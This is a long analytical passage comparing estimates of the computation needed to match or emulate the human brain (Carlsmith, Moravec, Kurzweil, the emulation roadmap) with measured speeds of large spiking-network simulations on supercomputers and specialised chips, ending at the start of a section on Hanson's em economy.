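Carlsmith defines a task as turning inputs into outputs in some specified way. His examples include taking a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* at the level of an average peer reviewer, and solving a new set of Putnam mathematics competition problems in six hours. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any such task that a human brain can do.

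He compares this to working out how many bricks you need for a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying it might convince you that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you wouldn't learn the smallest number that would do. Nor is there a clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge. Similarly, he thinks the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" covers several different ideas. One is the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Another is the computing power needed to do them in a brain-like way, which depends on how brain-like the method must be. The roadmap's emulation levels are possible answers to that question, which is why its estimates range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s.

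Carlsmith's definition of a task covers only turning inputs into outputs. It excludes properties such as phenomenal consciousness (having experiences), moral patienthood (mattering morally for one's own sake) and continuity with a particular person's identity. He writes that systems that match the brain's performance "may or may not also possess such properties". His model only has to match a generic human brain, so it doesn't need any particular person's memories. He is therefore estimating the computation for something like the roadmap's success criterion 4, the full range of human behaviour and learning. His estimate doesn't cover criteria 5, 6b and 6c, which require a particular person's memories, a mind and a continuing identity.

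### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's workings in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. He concentrates on signals between cells, because a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets every cell's signals right can therefore leave out the rest.

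He starts with spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. Many earlier authors assumed far higher firing rates, often around 100 per second. He prefers the low rates mainly because spikes use energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. (If Lennie is right, the human cortex as a whole couldn't sustain the rate of about 2.5 spikes per second in the cortex model that Senk and colleagues review.)

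Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers the 40 that Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 for the way a synapse's response rises and fades, with some margin for other complications. Multiplying by the number of arrivals per second gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

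The model must also work out when each neuron fires. The simplest method he considers applies one elementary operation to the neuron's summed inputs every 10 milliseconds, which takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The most demanding method he includes in his estimate runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he suspects that the upper end is more than necessary.

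His estimate has to include learning, unlike the two scenarios of Zanichelli and colleagues, because learning a new task is something a brain can do. He thinks learning needs no more than another 100 FLOP per arrival, because many of the changes involved are slow and the usual way of training artificial neural networks only about doubles the computation of running them. He adds nothing significant for the brain's other signalling, such as neuromodulation and the activity of glia, because these signals tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less clearly relevant to performance than spikes. One estimate he cites is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. His overall range stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s because he rounds each part to the nearest power of ten or so.

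Carlsmith notes that the range depends heavily on the decision to count spike arrivals. If the program instead updated every synapse once per millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Dendrites are another weak point. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the brain. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence for a high figure because it came from a single unpublished study, and Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work as well.

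He finds the reasons for thinking his range too high more persuasive than the reasons for thinking it too low. Counting synapses and spikes may overestimate the brain's useful computation, just as counting transistors would overestimate a computer chip's. The V100, a graphics processor, has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 per second. Someone who didn't understand how chips work might count one FLOP per transistor per clock tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually performs.

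This argument works for tasks but not for emulation. Reproducing the V100's transistors does require the larger amount. Carlsmith cites an attempt to simulate an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. The simulated chip ran at about a thousandth of its original speed, on a computer with a clock roughly a thousand times faster than the chip's own. A program that only had to produce the same results could have run much faster.

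The same is true of another reason he gives for lower figures. In recordings from live animals, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can vary along only about ten independent dimensions, so a model might track a few group variables and ignore the individual cells. Such a model could be enough to perform a task, but on Fiala's view it would lose what is specific to one person's brain.

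A circuit of about 30 neurons, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, illustrates the difference. Researchers who simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. Carlsmith infers that a model doesn't need one exact set of values to perform the circuit's task. An emulation of a particular lobster, however, would need that lobster's values, or at least values that respond to new conditions in the same way. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told him that most computational models can't reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

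### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and multiplies the computation by the size of the rest. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and Carlsmith sets out Moravec's reasoning. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges or movement in one patch of the visual field, and from his experience with robot vision he put each such detection at about 100 calculations. People can't tell separate images apart at more than about ten per second, so he allowed ten detections per second:

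10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

Moravec took the brain to be 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's dimensions imply 0.4 grams, which would lower the estimate to about 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of synapses instead of mass raises Moravec's estimate to as much as 10^15. Anders Sandberg, later co-author of the roadmap, objected in 1998 to scaling by volume and preferred to count neurons.

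The retina also does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash failed to appear, and adjust to changes in the light. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that, scaled up to a whole retina, one such network would need about 10^13 FLOP/s and another about 10^14. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

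The networks therefore need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed for the same piece of tissue. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, and nobody has shown that networks this large are necessary, so part of the gap may close. But the two estimates also use different standards of success. Moravec wanted a program to find the edges and movements in an image, while the networks had to predict the activity of particular cells, which is closer to what an emulation has to do.

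*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of the longer work, also describes an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. A neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. For a middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that a network as good as a human would need 100 times as much and the visual cortex spends 1 per cent of its capacity on this kind of task. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the task would take up 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His lowest and highest assumptions give 10^13 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up" and uses the result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

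### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to calculate an upper limit on its computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If a FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Assuming eight bits per FLOP lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s, and assuming the circuits in today's chips lowers it to about 10^19.

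Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because the brain doesn't have to compute in FLOPs, and in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Still, most of the experts he asked were confident that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain fall well below the ceiling.

The ceiling doesn't apply to emulation, because it concerns how much useful computation the brain can do with its energy, and the computation needed to simulate a physical process has no fixed relation to the energy the process uses. Carlsmith acknowledges that systems using very little energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to model. The roadmap's figure of 10^22 for the electrophysiological level is above the highest of the three ceilings, and its figure for single molecules exceeds that ceiling by a factor of more than 10^21.

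The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, on the reasoning that fast processors are of little use if data can't reach them in time. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's internal communication with that of the V100 and judged the brain's no better. By that reasoning, the brain may need 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

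AI Impacts got a much higher number using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a supercomputer can search a large random network by following links between points. AI Impacts treated each arrival of a spike at a synapse as following one link, which gave the brain about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In the mechanistic method, Carlsmith counts a similar number of spike arrivals but assigns only 1 to 100 FLOP to each. AI Impacts' estimate is higher almost entirely because of the supercomputer ratio, and nothing about neurons shows that the brain has the same ratio. Carlsmith reports both communication estimates but says he hasn't vetted either.

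### Carlsmith's conclusion and Kurzweil's two figures

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgments, and the first leaves up to an even chance that more than 10^15 is needed. He also warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

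The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already used different numbers for different purposes. In Carlsmith's account, Kurzweil's 2005 book gives two estimates of the computation needed to match what the brain does: 10^14 calculations per second, scaled up from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10^15, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. But for a simulation faithful enough to preserve someone's personality, he put the upper bound at 10^19. He counted 10^14 connections, each able to transmit about 200 times per second, for a total of about 10^16 transmissions per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per transmission to cover nonlinear effects in the dendrites.

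Kurzweil's figure for personality is 10,000 to 100,000 times his figures for function, and it matches the corrected total for the roadmap's spiking level. The match is partly luck, because he assumed that synapses transmit hundreds of times more often than Carlsmith thinks likely. At one transmission per second, the same calculation gives 10^17. His figures still differ enough that anyone who quotes "Kurzweil's estimate" of the brain's computing power needs to specify which one they mean.

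### Using a task estimate for an emulation

Someone might use Carlsmith's 10^15 as C, the computation needed per simulated second, because it is a recent and carefully argued figure for "the human brain". The next table applies this figure to the supercomputer Fugaku, which he rates at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, assuming that a program could use the machine's full speed.

| Estimate used as C | What the estimate is for | Speedup on Fugaku | Simulated time in one day |
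|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | the brain's tasks, by any method | 400 | 400 days |
| 10^18 | spiking emulation, as the roadmap prints it | 0.4 | 9.6 hours |
| 10^19 | spiking emulation, corrected | 0.04 | 58 minutes |
| 10^22 | electrophysiological emulation | 0.00004 | 3.5 seconds |

Using the task figure gives an estimated emulation speed 1,000 times higher than the roadmap's printed total for spiking networks does, and 10,000 times higher than the corrected total does. On this machine, the choice of figure also determines whether an emulated person would live faster or slower than everyone else.

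Carlsmith also gives reasons not to divide a real machine's rating by his figure. He assumes enough memory and communication to keep every processor busy, and warns that his estimates alone don't show which computers could match a human. His simplest FLOP is an addition of 8-bit numbers, whereas most supercomputer ratings count 64-bit operations.

Much of the gap between 10^15 and 10^19 FLOP/s is unrelated to the difference between performing the brain's tasks and emulating it. The mechanistic method gives 10^15 if there are 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. The corrected roadmap row instead updates every synapse at every time step, which accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of ten comes from the arithmetic in each update.

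If an emulation could skip the updates between spikes, C could be as low as 10^16, or perhaps lower. But someone would have to show that an event-driven model with simple synapses preserves a particular person's memories and character. Carlsmith's evidence for the 10^15 estimate doesn't show this, because he asked only whether a model could match a generic brain's performance. Anyone who uses that estimate as C is therefore assuming the premise of sufficient level.

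### Could an efficient equivalent be enough?

Someone might reply that a mind doesn't have to be a copy of a brain. If multiple realizability is true, perhaps a well-written program can have the same mental states without imitating neurons. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it into a skull, run it on little energy and specify it in a small genome, and could never redesign it from scratch. Computers don't face these constraints, and Carlsmith thinks much of what the brain does might be fairly easy for them. For example, one nerve cell that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply. A computer can do those operations directly, without modeling the cell. On this view, 10^15 FLOP/s might be more than one mind needs, and emulation would be an inefficient way to make minds.

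I think this reply has some force, though it gives up a good deal.

The reason to think an emulation would have a mind is that it copies the brain's internal causal workings. A program that only matches the brain's inputs and outputs doesn't copy those workings, so the reply has to assume that performing like a mind is enough to have one. Carlsmith's estimate can't support that assumption, because he left consciousness out of his analysis.

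The reply also changes what a speedup means. Unlike a brain model, a program that merely does the brain's tasks may contain nothing that corresponds to a second of anyone's life. Suppose that such a program takes a week to review a paper for *Nature* on a 10^15 FLOP/s computer. On a machine 1,000 times as fast, it finishes in about ten minutes. If a programmer then cuts the number of operations to a tenth, it finishes in about one minute. The program has done a week's human work in all three cases, but the last version has performed only a tenth as many operations as the others. Neither the output nor the number of operations shows how long the review lasted for the program, if it lasted any time at all.

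Writing an efficient equivalent of a circuit is also difficult in practice, because the programmer has to know what the circuit is for or train a program that finds its own way of doing the job. Emulation is meant to copy circuits without anyone having to understand them. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested how well standard neuroscience methods can reveal what a device computes. They applied the methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, whose every part they could observe and alter, and found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Training a program avoids this problem, but Carlsmith points out that training takes far more computation than running the finished system.

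The reply works better for economic questions. An employer who wants a job done may not care whether the worker is a copy of anyone, so the relevant quantity is the computation needed to match human performance. The result would be a forecast about capable AI systems, though, and would be of little use for estimating how fast an emulated person could live.

### The brain as a unit of measurement

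Some authors use a figure for the brain's computing power without claiming that a mind requires that much computation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) adapts the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much power they command. It multiplies a civilisation's power by the share used for computing and by the number of operations its hardware performs per joule, then divides the result by 10^16 FLOP/s to express it in "brain-equivalents". For example, if all the power humanity uses today, about 2 × 10^13 watts, went to hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, the hardware would run at 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents.

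Sharma describes the brain-equivalent as a reference unit, "not a literal claim" that so much computing reproduces a human mind, and sets whole-brain emulation aside because it needs data and conditions that the paper doesn't address. As a unit, 10^16 is a convention, like horsepower, and can't be wrong in the way an estimate of C can. But Sharma's uncertainty range is narrower than the range in the literature. The paper gives 10^15 to 10^17, citing the roadmap among its sources, and elsewhere extends the top to 10^18, while the roadmap's own table goes up to 10^43.

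The convention is also hard to follow consistently. Sharma considers a civilisation that has 10^16 watts, roughly the sunlight that reaches a planet, and spends 1 per cent of it on computing. This gives 10^26 FLOP/s, or 10^10 brain-equivalents, which Sharma describes as "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant". The surrounding text discusses personal assistants and scientific search, for which a unit of task performance is reasonable. But if those minds were emulations running at normal speed, at the corrected 10^19 FLOP per simulated second, the same computers could run only ten million of them, or one for every thousand inhabitants. At 10^22 FLOP per simulated second, they could run ten thousand.

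## How fast brain simulations run on real machines

Dividing a computer's rated speed by the number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity gives the right speedup only if the simulation can run at the full rated speed. This premise of usable throughput is the easiest of the five to test, because neuroscientists have timed spiking simulations on machines ranging from single graphics cards to the fastest supercomputers. On two of the largest machines, the simulations ran at only one or two per cent of the arithmetic speed those machines reach on a standard speed test.

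### One square millimetre of cortex

Researchers have most often timed a model of a patch of cortex, which Senk and colleagues review. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron, and each neuron fires 3.2 times per second on average. (Rounding the number of neurons up to 100,000 gives the lower figure of about 2.5 times per second.) Engineers use the model as a benchmark, a fixed task for comparing machines. A result counts only if the firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons match a reference simulation, since a less accurate program could run faster by doing less work.

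When the model first appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record, a simulation that ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors from the chip company Graphcore. The table shows the progress in between.

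| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 computers with conventional processors | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2018 | one graphics processor (GPU) | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2021 | one GPU | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 20 |
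| 2026 | four Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 22.7 |

Better chips explain much of the improvement on conventional processors and GPUs, but SpiNNaker's progress came from software. Its designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond, and with the benchmark's steps of 0.1 milliseconds it ran 20 times slower than real time. A year later, programmers reached real time on the same type of chip by redistributing the work. Neither the model nor the chip's rated speed had changed, so H / C per chip would have been the same both times.

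The speed record improved by only about a tenth between 2023 and 2026 and is still far from the hundredfold speedup that Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers want.

In these tests, speed rose by less than the amount of hardware added, so usable throughput per processor fell. In 2018, going from three conventional computers to twelve made the simulation 1.9 times faster and used 70 per cent more energy for each spike arrival. In 2022, adding a second computer made the simulation 1.26 times faster. On the Graphcore machine, going from four processors to eight made the simulation slower, and the best speedup with eight was 15.6.

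### What a computer does in each time step

A time-driven program repeats the same cycle throughout the simulation. Schöfmann and colleagues divide it into four phases:

- Update: each processor core calculates the new state of its own neurons and records which of them have fired.
- Collocate: the cores pack the identities of those neurons into buffers, ready for sending.
- Communicate: the cores exchange the buffers.
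- Deliver: each core looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired, and adds each synapse's strength to the input that the receiving neuron will get once the signal has had time to travel.

The update phase contains most of the arithmetic but takes the least time, and delivery takes the most. One spike goes to thousands of neurons whose data lie scattered through memory. To deliver it, the core fetches an address, adds one number and fetches the next address. The Graphcore cores can update neurons in pairs, but they must deliver spikes one synapse at a time because each addition goes to a different place. On conventional machines, cores spend most of their time waiting for data. *NeuroRing* (2026), a paper on running the benchmark on reconfigurable chips, also identifies the large number of targets per spike as the reason communication is a major design problem.

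The Graphcore processors reduce the waiting by giving each core 624 kilobytes of its own fast memory. Holding the whole benchmark takes at least four processors. Using eight processors halves the work per core, but the spikes have further to travel, and here the extra communication took more time than the lighter load saved.

Uneven work also slows the simulation, because all the cores must finish an operation before any can start the next. In the fastest configuration, a thread (one of six tasks that a core runs in turn) handles 2.7 active synapses per step on average, but the busiest thread handles about 18, and the others have to wait for it.

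By a rough count, the benchmark requires little arithmetic. If updating a neuron takes 10 FLOP and each spike arrival takes 1 FLOP, it needs about 8.7 × 10^9 FLOP per simulated second, nearly nine-tenths of it for updates. The four Graphcore processors together have 5,888 cores, each running at 1.85 billion clock cycles per second. If every core performed just one operation per cycle, H / C would predict a speedup of about 1,250, 55 times the measured one. For eight processors it would predict 2,500, about 160 times the best measurement.

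The record also depends on the model being small enough to fit in the memory next to the processor cores. Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes per synapse. At that rate, the 10^14 synapses of a human brain would take up 700 terabytes. Each processor has about 0.9 gigabytes of this memory, so storing them would take almost 800,000 processors. Schöfmann and colleagues already expect difficulty fitting the next larger benchmark models, which have at least ten times as many neurons.

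### Monkey and mouse cortex

Larger models on ordinary hardware run slower than real time. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. They represented each area by a one-square-millimetre patch on its own GPU, for a total of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds.

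In 2018, a single GPU of the same type, the V100, took 1.8 seconds to simulate each second of the benchmark. A macaque patch has about 1.7 times as many neurons and 2.5 times as many synapses as the benchmark, but the simulation was eight times slower. The two projects used different programs, so the exchange of spikes between computers may not account for the whole difference. Golosio and colleagues identify this exchange as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

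The mouse cortex model that ran on Fugaku has more detailed neurons. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a post on a personal blog, the model divides each neuron into a tree of compartments and takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1* (2026), which announces a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists Fugaku at 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s on Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a huge system of linear equations. The mouse simulation's estimated throughput was about 1.7 per cent of that. On this evidence, a model with detailed neurons uses very little of a computer's processing capacity, even though it does more arithmetic per spike than a network of simple neurons and so might be expected to use the processors more fully.

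The blog's timing also allows an estimate of C that doesn't rely on the roadmap's assumptions. Each simulated second took 32 seconds of computing at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Scaling from the mouse model's 9 million neurons to the human brain's 86 billion gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about twice the roadmap's corrected total for electrophysiology. This is only a rough check, because human neurons differ from mouse neurons in shape and number of synapses, and both the throughput and the timing are approximate.

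### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain and 47.8 trillion synapses. The model, also called the Digital Brain, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and four types of synapse. *CerebroSim* describes a 2024 version of the same size that ran on 14,012 GPUs. Lu and colleagues measured how long it took to simulate one second of brain activity at three average firing rates.

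| Average firing rate | Wall-clock time per simulated second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 7 spikes per second | 65 seconds | 0.015 |
| 15 spikes per second | 78.8 seconds | 0.013 |
| 30 spikes per second | 118.8 seconds | 0.008 |

At the lowest rate, one day of simulated time would take 65 days to compute. A human brain probably fires less often than that, but lower rates wouldn't make the simulation much faster. Extending the trend in the table to a firing rate of zero still gives about 50 seconds of computing per simulated second, presumably for work the program does in every step whether or not anything fires.

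Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access and communication. In their model, some small blocks of tissue have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so some computers handle far more traffic than others. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors are the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

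The arrangement of connections can affect a simulation's speed more than their number. In Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer took 2,481 seconds per simulated second. A later network on the same machine had three times as many neurons, connected according to the distances between them, and took 322 seconds. A model of the cerebellum with a billion neurons ran slightly faster than real time, with steps of 1 millisecond. The cerebellum has few synapses per neuron and a regular, repeating layout, which is easier to divide among processors.

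*CerebroSim* describes the largest of these models by synapse count, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng, Lyu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou ran it on 18,432 nodes (separate computers within a supercomputer) of LineShine in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.444 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1.1 per cent of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1.206 × 10^14 per node). Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, reports that the whole machine reaches about 80 per cent of its peak on the Linpack benchmark, which involves large blocks of regular arithmetic.

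The paper doesn't publish enough to work out a real-time factor. It gives about 2,900 seconds of computing time, but neither how much simulated time this covered nor the length of a time step. At the sustained rate, the run performed about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cover about 20 hours of simulated time if C were 10^15 and 70 seconds if C were 10^18. The same figures show how far off H / C can be when H is the peak:

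| Cost per simulated second (C) | Speedup from peak speed | Speedup from sustained speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 2,200 | 24 |
| 10^16 FLOP | 220 | 2.4 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.2 | 0.024 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.22 | 0.0024 |

If C is 10^18, an emulated person would live more than twice as fast as everyone else at the machine's peak speed, but 41 times slower at its sustained speed. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that a different brain model would use the machine as inefficiently as this one does. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku was roughly as inefficient, but two simulations aren't enough to establish a general rule.

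### How well the work divides

*CerebroSim* reports that its simulation scaled well, although it used only 1.1 per cent of the machine's peak speed. In a test of weak scaling, where the model grows in proportion to the machine, going from 144 nodes to 18,432 made the machine 128 times larger and raised throughput about 116-fold, an efficiency of 91 per cent. Including the time to start and finish the program, efficiency was 77 per cent. A program can use little of the peak speed and still scale well, because it can waste the same fraction of every node's capacity however many nodes it has.

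Weak scaling matters for simulating a larger brain or more brains, but running one mind faster requires strong scaling, in which the model stays the same and the number of nodes grows. The whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes, an efficiency of 94 per cent. A model a quarter of the size ran about 14 times faster on 16 times as many nodes.

The half-brain model scaled at 93 per cent efficiency up to 9,216 nodes, but efficiency fell to 71 per cent at 18,432 nodes, so the last doubling made it only about one and a half times faster. Each node had less to calculate, so the calculations no longer took long enough for communication to finish in the background. Hanson's assumption that a mind's cost rises in proportion to its speed would also fail beyond the point where efficiency drops. The whole-brain run already used four-fifths of LineShine, so no test has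 shown how such a model would behave on a machine hundreds of times larger.

### The latency limit

Even a very short message takes time to reach the next node. On LineShine, this delay, called latency, is 1.07 microseconds for a single network hop.

Suppose an emulation uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds and runs 1,000 times faster than a living brain. Each step then has to finish within 100 nanoseconds of wall-clock time, less than a tenth of the time a single hop takes. If the nodes had to exchange spikes after every step, the speedup could not exceed

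0.1 milliseconds / 1.07 microseconds ≈ 93,

even if the arithmetic took no time at all. More processors wouldn't raise this limit. The Graphcore benchmark, whose shortest signal delay equals one step, does exchange spikes every step, and completes a whole cycle in about 4.4 microseconds. At 1,000 times normal speed it would have to do so 44 times faster.

Signals in the brain also take time to travel, and a simulation can take advantage of this. If a spike needs 2 milliseconds to reach the neurons on another node, nothing it does can affect them sooner. That node can calculate 20 steps before it needs the message. The limit is therefore

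speedup ≤ d / L

where d is the shortest signal delay between neurons on different nodes and L is the time that it takes to exchange messages. The next table applies this to a single hop on LineShine.

| Shortest delay between nodes (d) | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 93 |
| 1 millisecond | 930 |
| 7.6 milliseconds | 7,100 |
| 35.4 milliseconds | 33,000 |

The last two delays are the average and maximum in *CerebroSim*, 75.7 and 354 steps, assuming each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds. Steps of 1 millisecond would make the average delay 76 milliseconds, implausibly long for signals within one brain, so the shorter step is more likely. The model's minimum delay is one step.

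The program already uses the longer delays. In each step it first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then sends those due later if there is time to spare. It also combines small messages heading the same way, because the average message is only 357 bytes and the network needs several thousand bytes per message to reach full speed. Together these methods made the simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than it was with standard communication routines.

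To run a mind 1,000 times faster on this network, engineers would need to keep neurons connected by delays shorter than about 1.1 milliseconds on the same node. Neighbouring neurons generally have the shortest delays, so each node could hold a compact piece of tissue. But dividing the same brain among more nodes, known as strong scaling, makes each piece smaller and moves more short-delay connections onto the network. Adding hardware can therefore lower the maximum speed that latency allows.

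A millionfold speedup would require the shortest simulated delay between nodes to be longer than a second, about 30 times the longest delay in the model. A faster network would relax this requirement, but the speed of light sets a limit. At that speedup, a step of 0.1 milliseconds lasts a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light travels 3 centimetres. Even a signal with the longest delay, 35 milliseconds, would have 35 nanoseconds to arrive, enough for light to travel about 10 metres. The computer would have to be very compact, and neurons with the shortest delays between them would have to be within centimetres of each other.

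Hardware designed for brain simulation might do better than supercomputers. BrainScaleS-2, for example, is an analogue chip whose circuits behave like neurons, so FLOP/s would be a poor measure of its speed. But each of its neuron circuits has only 256 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the one-square-millimetre benchmark would need over 2,000 of the chips.

### What the fast models leave out

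None of the human-scale simulations emulates an actual person's brain. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that Thomas Nowotny, who works on simulation software at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that "we can't actually build brains". His point was that a simulation can be as large as a brain without being a simulation of the brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls the Digital Brain the closest thing so far to a true model of a human brain, but finds that no existing model has all the components thought necessary for emulation.

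The wiring in these simulations is mostly guesswork. *CerebroSim* starts from MRI scans, which show how much grey matter each small block of tissue contains and roughly how strongly the blocks connect. The program then chooses the individual synapses, their strengths and their delays at random within those constraints. The Digital Brain also uses scans, with blocks 3 millimetres on each side, and gives each neuron about 1,000 incoming synapses in the cortex and about 100 in the cerebellum. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model to match recorded brain activity and got a correlation of over 0.65 with a real brain on a visual task. That correlation is only weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly.

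Random wiring also lets the software behind *CerebroSim* recreate a neuron's synapses from a short random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them all. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original in a test on part of the brain. An emulation could not use this shortcut, because a person's memories and skills presumably depend on synapse strengths that no seed would reproduce. It would have to store those strengths and fetch them whenever a spike arrived, and fetching synapses is already the slowest part of the cycle.

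Senk and colleagues note that the benchmark's activity statistics stay the same when every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength, so a program could pass the accuracy tests without representing synapses individually. Schöfmann and colleagues stored each synapse separately but kept its strength fixed.

Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. Adding it would increase memory traffic, since the simulation would have to change synapses as well as read them. Learning is one of the main reasons neuroscientists want faster simulations, because changes in the brain's connections can take days or weeks. At the record speed, simulating a day of activity in one square millimetre of cortex takes about an hour, but that simulation doesn't include learning.

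## Economic models in which speed is bought

Even someone who doubts that a brain model will ever run a thousand times faster than a living brain can ask what people would pay for if it did. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that companies can make emulations, or "ems", cheaply, perhaps within a century, and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out how they would live. In his economy, ems or their employers buy speed, much as a firm rents office space. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth of it. By the same convention, a mega-em runs at a million times human speed.

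### Why twice the speed costs about twice as much

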